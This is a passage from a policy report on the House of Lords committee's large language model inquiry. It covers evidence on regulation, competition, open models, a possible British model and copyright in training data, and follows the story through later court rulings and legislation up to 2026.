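Witnesses also discussed foreign rules outside the session devoted to that subject (QQ 46–50). Wendy Hall called the EU's risk-based approach a sensible start but said people feared it would restrict innovation too much (Q31). She added that American developers would look to Washington. Larter admired President Biden's executive order because it combined controls on frontier models with a plan for using AI across government (Q82). Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the EU was making a mistake by regulating general-purpose models regardless of their use (Q103). He said some of his customers worked in entertainment, where a false statement did no harm. He feared that Europe, already behind the US and China, would spend its creative energy on compliance and end up adding "a cookie" to technology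 bought from them (Q102). Like Meta and Microsoft, he had a commercial interest, because rules on uses place fewer duties on developers. The committee advised the UK to learn from the US, the EU and China without copying any of them.

### Conflicts of interest

A government can be captured without any lobbying if its officials know too little and rely on a small circle of industry experts. Ministers needed such people, and Hogarth was the obvious example. He had invested in AI companies before he took the unpaid job of running the taskforce. At Q7 he said that he and Sarah Munby, the department's Permanent Secretary and most senior civil servant, had reviewed all his investments, identified those within the taskforce's scope and agreed on safeguards, including the sale of shares. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable holdings for an unpaid post.

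The Chair thanked Hogarth but wanted the public to see how the department had managed the conflicts, and said she might write to the Secretary of State to suggest this. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny but said the department was waiting until the sales were complete. In its report, the committee praised people who accept a financial loss to enter public service. It recommended that the Government say more about the safeguards for senior AI appointments and confirm publicly within six months that they are in place.

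The committee had potential conflicts of its own. Baroness Fraser told witnesses that she sat on the board of the British Library, which houses the Alan Turing Institute, and Lord Kamall said that he advised the Startup Coalition. Michael Wooldridge, the committee's specialist adviser, held a post at the Turing Institute, two of whose staff gave evidence. Hall told the committee that he had designed a plan for a British LLM (Q35), an idea the committee later supported. Advisers do not vote on reports, and the committee printed declarations of interest in an appendix, though these do not show how much influence a connection had.

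### Competition as a policy objective

Brooks's most successful request was for the Government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective" (Q8). He argued that weak action in the past had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted him and recommended making market competition an explicit objective, but it left out the word "open". It did not want ministers to favour open models over closed ones, or the reverse, but it asked them to ensure that new rules did not stifle low-risk open developers.

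The Competition and Markets Authority had similarly concluded in its own review of the market that good outcomes required both open and closed models at the frontier. A mixture also suited British industry, because 88% of the UK's roughly 3,170 AI companies were small or very small, and few were likely to build LLMs themselves. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said he would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could be frozen in their current state (Q141), but he worried about how the next generation might help criminals.

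The committee called the danger of regulatory capture "real and growing". It noted that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed one industry group, while Meta and IBM backed a rival group that favoured openness. Some of the strongest warnings about capture also came from interested parties. Andreessen Horowitz, which told the committee that talk of AI risk could create a "government-protected cartel", is a venture capital firm that benefits when start-ups can enter the market. The committee recommended that the department measure how new policies affect competition, have outsiders systematically challenge its thinking, train its officials better and consult publicly on technical standards.

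The Government's reply of May 2024 did not satisfy the Chair, Baroness Stowell. According to Computer Weekly, she wrote to the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, to criticise the lack of action on competition and on capture in key public bodies. She still wanted competition to become an explicit objective. By the time the Lords debated the report that November, a new government was considering AI legislation. Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* quotes her warning ministers against policies that would limit open-source development or exclude "innovative smaller players".

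### A British model

Hall proposed a sovereign LLM, meaning one under British control, as the answer to dependence on American companies. She said the country had "missed cloud", so the security agencies and the health service had to buy American cloud services, and that the same would happen with generative AI (Q35). She had supported the taskforce because she expected it to consider a national model, and she hoped it would return to the idea.

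Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, a body that helps companies adopt new technology, used Norway to show how much computing power a national model could require. Norway was building one because American models covered its language poorly, and the first version had used all of the country's academic computing capacity for three months. Britain had less need of its own model, since the leading ones already worked in English. Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow thought the public sector's data was at least as important as any model. Health, environmental and geographical records were a national resource, she said, but the Government had no clear way of valuing them or deciding who should have access (Q33).

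The committee recommended that ministers explore the options for a government language model. It considered an off-the-shelf model too risky and thought officials were badly placed to build one from scratch. It preferred that an outside developer build a model to a high specification, which the Government would then run on its own secure computers. This would address Hogarth's concern about taxpayer data without competing against the largest companies. In a House of Lords debate in November 2024, Lord Knight asked whether Britain had already "missed the boat" in frontier models. He suggested that it might do better to build public services on existing models, open or closed.

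### The companies in 2026

The committee correctly expected open models to spread and improve but not to overtake the best closed ones within three years. In late 2026 the leading open models are still some months behind.

Sherman returned to Parliament on 25 February 2026, this time with Ginny Badanes of Microsoft. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records their answers, which the witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct. Sherman described an open model as "a glass box instead of a black box", because people who distrust Meta's account of a model can examine it themselves (Q90). He said, as an example, that the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had worked with its counterparts abroad to test Llama and other models, and had developed a shared method for doing so (Q97).

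That is better evidence for openness than anything Sherman offered in 2023, but it concerns models that Meta had already released. He called open release "one of our approaches" and did not promise it for every future model, so his evidence does not show that Meta's leading models are still open in late 2026.

Neither Microsoft nor Meta brought up licensing. Badanes asked for risk-based obligations that would work across borders and apply to high-impact and highly capable systems, and for labels showing where online content came from (Q98). Both witnesses complained that rules differed too much between countries. Badanes added that both companies were big and would "figure it out" (Q94). This was essentially Sherman's 2023 argument about who can afford to comply with complicated regulation.

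Badanes and Sherman remained imprecise about liability. Baroness Chakrabarti asked who should be responsible if a model gave someone bad legal advice or encouraged a suicidal person (Q94). Badanes said responsibility should follow "meaningful control", which might lie with the developer, the deployer, the platform or a malicious user. Sherman said he would not feel comfortable recommending a legal framework and was glad that the decision was Parliament's. He later said that if tests showed a model to be dangerous, one response was to "withdraw the model" (Q97), but nobody asked him how Meta would withdraw an open model.

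## Copyright: what rights holders and AI companies told the committee

Under UK law in 2023, anyone who copied a protected work needed the owner's permission unless an exception applied. One exception allowed copying for text and data mining, in which a computer analyses many works to find patterns, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright, proposed extending the exception to commercial mining. The committee criticised the plan in an earlier report, and ministers dropped it. The IPO then began talks between AI companies and rights holders on a voluntary code.

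The inquiry had to consider whether a company needed a licence to train a commercial model on protected works. Companies could argue that training was not copying, or that an exception for temporary copies covered it. They could also train their models in a country with looser rules.

### The rights holders' case

At the hearing on 7 November 2023, Lord Foster of Bath read out Google's assurance that it always sought to comply with intellectual property law when training its models. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the companies were not complying (Q52). He said they infringed copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" when they collected, stored and processed books. As evidence he cited Books3, a dataset of about 120,000 pirated titles, and model outputs that he said could only have come from published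 books. Meta's paper on LLaMA 1, published that February, had listed Books3 among the model's training data.

Richard Mollet spoke for RELX, which owns the scientific publisher Elsevier and also builds AI tools. He said UK law was "pretty clear" that a commercial company needed permission to mine text, and suggested that American developers might be relying on US law. He was also worried about quality, because publishers have less reason to pay for checking and peer review if anyone can use the results for free. After ChatGPT's release, researchers had asked Elsevier for papers that the chatbot had cited but that did not exist.

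Hayleigh Bosher, who teaches copyright law at Brunel and represented neither side, agreed that training involved reproduction and needed a licence. She was more careful than Conway about the facts and would not say that all AI infringed copyright, because developers disclosed neither their data nor their private licences. She also pointed out that Google paid the music industry for the lyrics in its lyrics service, while its chatbot could supply lyrics without a licence.

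Baroness Harding asked why training a model counted as copying rather than reading (Q54). Neil Lawrence had told members in September that LLMs had left this distinction "absolutely in tatters". Conway replied that a computer has to copy a text to process it. He expected developers to rely on the exception for temporary copies, but said it applied only if the original work had no economic value, whereas he represented a £7 billion industry.

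That misstated the rule. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires the temporary *copy* to have no independent economic significance, so the exception can apply to a copy of a valuable book. But the copy must also be transient or incidental, and a developer that keeps a dataset and trains several models on it would find this hard to show. Bosher told the committee in writing that the exception was narrow and did not cover LLMs.

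In oral evidence, she answered that purpose matters more than technology. People read a book to enjoy the story, whereas a developer processes it to build a business. This does not fully answer Baroness Harding, because a barrister who reads a textbook for professional gain needs no licence. Purpose affects which exceptions are available, but infringement starts with copying, so the technical question remains.

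Conway wanted developers to ask permission, disclose what they had used, pay for it and credit the source (Q58). He suggested that owners of large catalogues could negotiate directly, while smaller firms on both sides could use collective licences, under which one body grants rights for many owners. He also proposed a searchable register of the works in training data (Q59). He supported the IPO's talks but thought they would fail unless developers accepted that copyright applied, and he wanted a "legislative handbrake". Mollet was more hopeful and asked whether the two sides were so far apart.

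Mollet also described the EU's system, in which companies may mine works commercially unless the owner has expressly refused (Q60). He thought this "opt-out" worked "tolerably well", though it was harder to attach a refusal to individual works scattered across the internet. Bosher noted that an opt-out makes sense only where the law has already created an exception to copyright. Otherwise, the user must ask the owner first.

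### Personal data in training

Arnav Joshi, a senior associate at the law firm Clifford Chance, spoke about data protection rather than copyright. He said he had not seen widespread breaches (Q55). Developers generally relied on "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its need for personal data against people's rights. Regulators in Italy, France and Germany had examined such claims and, with few exceptions, accepted them. In Britain a company mostly assessed its own risks and had to consult the Information Commissioner's Office only if they were high.

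The Bishop of Leeds asked how someone could correct a falsehood (Q57). Joshi said a developer could remove information about a person from the training data, but the change would take effect only in the next model, perhaps six months or a year later. Until then, the developer could filter the output. Bosher added that removal would not stop a model from generating false claims. She said a chatbot had generated the claim that she went to Harvard, though that claim appeared nowhere online.

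### What the companies answered

Ben Brooks of Stability AI set out the developers' position at the first hearing. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that training was an acceptable use of existing data, and that fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, protected it (Q4). He cited no UK copyright exception, although his company was based in Britain. He warned that if the UK forced licensing on the industry, development would go "across the Channel or across the pond" (Q8).

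Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 2 billion images from the web. Brooks said that creators could opt out, and that the company had received about 165 million requests, which it would honour in "upcoming training". If each request covered one image, creators had opted out about 8% of the images. These figures don't distinguish between other owners who were content and those who had never heard of the scheme.

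On 14 November Lord Foster asked Meta and Microsoft whether a company that used protected material to build a commercial LLM should pay the owner (Q77). Meta's Rob Sherman told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the company used "public data" and complied with the law wherever it applied. Public data is data that anyone can access, and much of it is under copyright. Lord Foster asked if Sherman meant that Meta had used no copyrighted material, and Sherman said he was not the right person to answer.

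Sherman was wary of making developers sign agreements with individual rights holders or pay for content that had, in effect, no economic value for them. A single blog post may be worth almost nothing to Meta, but a billion posts are worth a great deal, which is an argument for collective licences rather than free use.

Owen Larter of Microsoft pointed to copyright exceptions for AI training in the EU and Japan, but did not mention that copyright owners in the EU can refuse to let their work be used. He also said that Microsoft would take on the legal risk if customers faced copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools. Lord Foster welcomed this but said he was asking about how the model was created. Larter talked about the need for clarity, large datasets and competition instead of answering.

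A week later Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that a crawler, the program that collects web pages, could not check whether a text was under copyright, because no register of copyrighted works exists (QQ 106–107). He said Google instead let website owners opt out of crawling through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should skip, and had extended the system to cover training for its chatbot, Bard. He said developers could not yet completely remove the effect of a work from a trained model (Q108), and that rights holders would find it harder to protect their rights if every developer released its models' weights.

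Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called opt-outs "great", but his own example showed a weakness in them (Q109). If he sent friends a passage from *Harry Potter* in a Google chat, Google would have lawful access to the chat even though someone else owned the passage. Similarly, a novelist whose book appears on a website without permission cannot opt out through robots.txt, because the website's owner controls that file.

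When the Chair asked Ghahramani whether his message to creators was "Suck it up", he said it was not (Q110). He called their concerns "very valid" if a model exactly reproduced their work. But most of them also objected to training that left no recognisable copy in the output, and he did not say whether Google owed them anything for such training.

### Whether models store what they learn

Brooks told members that a model does not store its training data but learns to read and write from it (QQ 2 and 11). This is largely right as a description of the technology, since a finished model consists of weights rather than files. But a model that can reproduce a passage word for word must hold it in some form. Brooks accepted that models sometimes recall material that appears too often in the data, and Ghahramani said that preventing exact reproduction "can be challenging".

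The argument also covers only the final model. PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* summarises later work by Bosher and Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex on the stages of AI development. Developers typically make several copies of a work as they index it, clean it, remove duplicates and split the text into the small units that a model processes. A developer who makes these copies in the UK needs a licence or an exception under UK law, even if the final model contains no copies.

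### Bias and small developers

Brooks and Larter argued that models trained on less data would be more biased. Ghahramani said (Q107) that more data improved general ability, but that a small, high-quality collection was very useful for specialist tasks such as medicine. Most developers, he said, combined the two. He did not think machine-generated text could replace human writing, because its quality was too low and the model producing it would also need training data.

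This is good evidence that developers need broad data, but it doesn't show that they should get it for free. Bias also depends on whose work is missing, and adding more of the same web pages does not correct that. Opt-outs, which the companies preferred, also shrink the dataset, so if the argument counts against licensing, it counts against opt-outs too. None of the company witnesses cited a test comparing a model trained on licensed data with one trained on the open web.

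Larter's claim that strict rules would leave training to "only very, very large companies" is more persuasive. Andrulis, who ran a much smaller firm, said that letting owners search for their work and demand its removal would be a "massive hindrance". Negotiating thousands of separate contracts would also favour companies with large legal departments. Collective licensing would reduce that burden, but witnesses disagreed about whether it could work on this scale. The Copyright Licensing Agency said that practical schemes already existed, while the IP Federation, an industry body, thought licensing was "not feasible for large scale AI". Small rights holders are also at a disadvantage, because developers have more reason to negotiate with a national newspaper than with an illustrator.

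### OpenAI's written answer

OpenAI missed its hearing and replied in writing on 5 December. The committee had asked for its position on copyrighted training data and for ways to build models without such data. OpenAI stated in its *Written evidence (LLM0113)* that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

OpenAI's reason was that copyright covers blog posts, photographs, forum posts, scraps of software code and government documents as well as books and films. A developer that avoided all of these would be left with works more than a century old. OpenAI thought training only on those works might make "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

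Copyrighted material can also be licensed, so the sentence is not an admission that OpenAI could not exist without infringement, though many people have read it that way. In the same answer OpenAI listed licensed data as one of its three main sources, alongside public web pages and information from users and human trainers, and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. The company showed that a leading model needs copyrighted works, but not that it was unable to pay for them.

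OpenAI also wrote that copyright law "does not forbid training", without saying which country's law it meant. The company supported opt-outs and said it was an industry leader in offering them.

### The committee's recommendations

Viscount Camrose, who was also responsible for intellectual property, had told members on 28 November that infringement was not "a necessary precondition" for successful AI (Q142). But he would not say whether current practices were lawful, and the Government was waiting for the courts (Q143). Sherman had predicted that the courts would need "a decade or more".

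In its report the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee replied that the Government could not "sit on its hands" for that long. Judges might decide cases on narrow grounds and companies might settle, while disputed practices became normal. The committee considered it unfair for technology firms to profit from other people's work "without permission or compensation". It did not find that any particular company had broken the law. It recommended that:

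- the Government publish its view on whether copyright law protected rights holders well enough, with options for new legislation if there was major uncertainty;
- ministers prepare to settle the dispute themselves, by legislation if necessary, if the IPO talks had not succeeded by spring 2024;
- the IPO's code let creators exercise their rights fully, through either an opt-in or an opt-out;
- developers state whether their crawlers were collecting data for AI training or for something else;
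- the code include a way for rights holders to check training data;
- the Government help to create large licensed datasets and use its own purchasing to reward good practice.

The recommendation on crawlers came from a problem publishers faced. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, had explained that publishers could not always tell whether a crawler served a search engine or an AI model. If they blocked a search engine's crawler by mistake, they could lose readers and revenue.

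The committee's neutrality on opt-outs is hard to reconcile with its view of fairness. Under an opt-out, a company can use the work of anyone who has not objected, without permission or payment. Getty Images, the photo agency, had told members that this contradicted the basic principle of copyright.

On 6 February 2024, four days after the committee reported, the Government announced that the IPO's working group would not be able to agree on a code.

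### The Government's reply

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, sent the Government's reply on 17 April, and the committee published it on 2 May. According to Copyright Agency's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on Gen AI* (2024), ministers wanted the AI and creative sectors to "grow together in partnership" and noted that companies were beginning to strike licensing deals.

In a letter to Donelan the same day, Stowell (2024) was pleased that the Government shared the committee's view of the stakes and the overall approach, but she was much harsher about copyright. UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* quotes her as calling the Government's work "inadequate and deteriorating". She accused ministers of avoiding a contentious subject and called their failure to act a "de facto endorsement" of what technology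 firms were doing. Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse* reports that her letter dismissed the IPO talks as a "failed series of roundtables".

A week later Baroness Stowell asked Camrose in the Lords what the Government was doing to get collective licensing started, so that smaller rights holders would not be left behind. Hansard's *AI* (2024) records that he thanked her for an important letter and began by stressing how difficult the problem was. Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that the Government's strategy was balanced. The governing party lost a general election in July.

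### Consultation and legislation

The new Labour government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024. Its preferred option would have allowed commercial mining unless owners reserved their rights, and would have increased disclosure by developers. This revived much of the 2022 plan but added an opt-out like the EU's.

Rights holders campaigned against the proposal. OpenAI did not like it either, although it had praised opt-outs in 2023. Its *UK AI and copyright consultation* described difficulties with the option and argued that British leadership in AI depended on a policy that recognised "the crucial role of data".

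The Lords voted several times to amend the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 so that developers would have to disclose the works they had used, but the Commons rejected the amendments each time. The Act requires only that the Government publish an economic assessment and a report. Mondaq's *House of Lords committee endorses licensing first approach to AI and copyright* gives the deadline as 18 March 2026 and lists the report's subjects as transparency, licensing, technical standards and enforcement, including for systems developed abroad.

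### The first judgment

The High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, two years after Sherman's forecast. Getty had accused Stability AI, where Brooks worked when he gave evidence, of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK.

The remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's works. She found for Getty only on a limited trade mark claim, over images that included Getty's watermarks. Her decision supports Brooks's account of how Stable Diffusion works, but a week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them. In December the English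 judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright claim.

The courts moved faster than Sherman expected, but the committee was right that they might decide on narrow grounds. The judgment did not settle whether training a commercial model in Britain requires a licence. It also made the location of training more important than witnesses had suggested in 2023. Bosher had said that owners can generally sue where the harm occurs (Q63), but Getty's main claim never reached judgment because of where the copying took place.

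### The second report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026), by then chaired by Baroness Keeley, returned to the subject in a March 2026 report on AI and the creative industries. It concluded that copyright law was not out of date. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), members blamed widespread unlicensed use and developers' lack of openness about it. They wanted the Government to rule out an exception for commercial mining, a firmer position than the committee had taken in 2024.

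The Government published its own report on 18 March and abandoned its preference for an exception with an opt-out. It confirmed this in its reply to the committee in May. WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) quotes Baroness Keeley, who welcomed the change and said the opt-out would have been "unworkable" and unfair to individual rights holders.

The committee had also asked for a clear policy decision within 12 months. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, ministers shared many of its concerns but wanted to take longer before legislating. By May 2026, rights holders had twice defeated a commercial exception, but they still had no general right to find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work.
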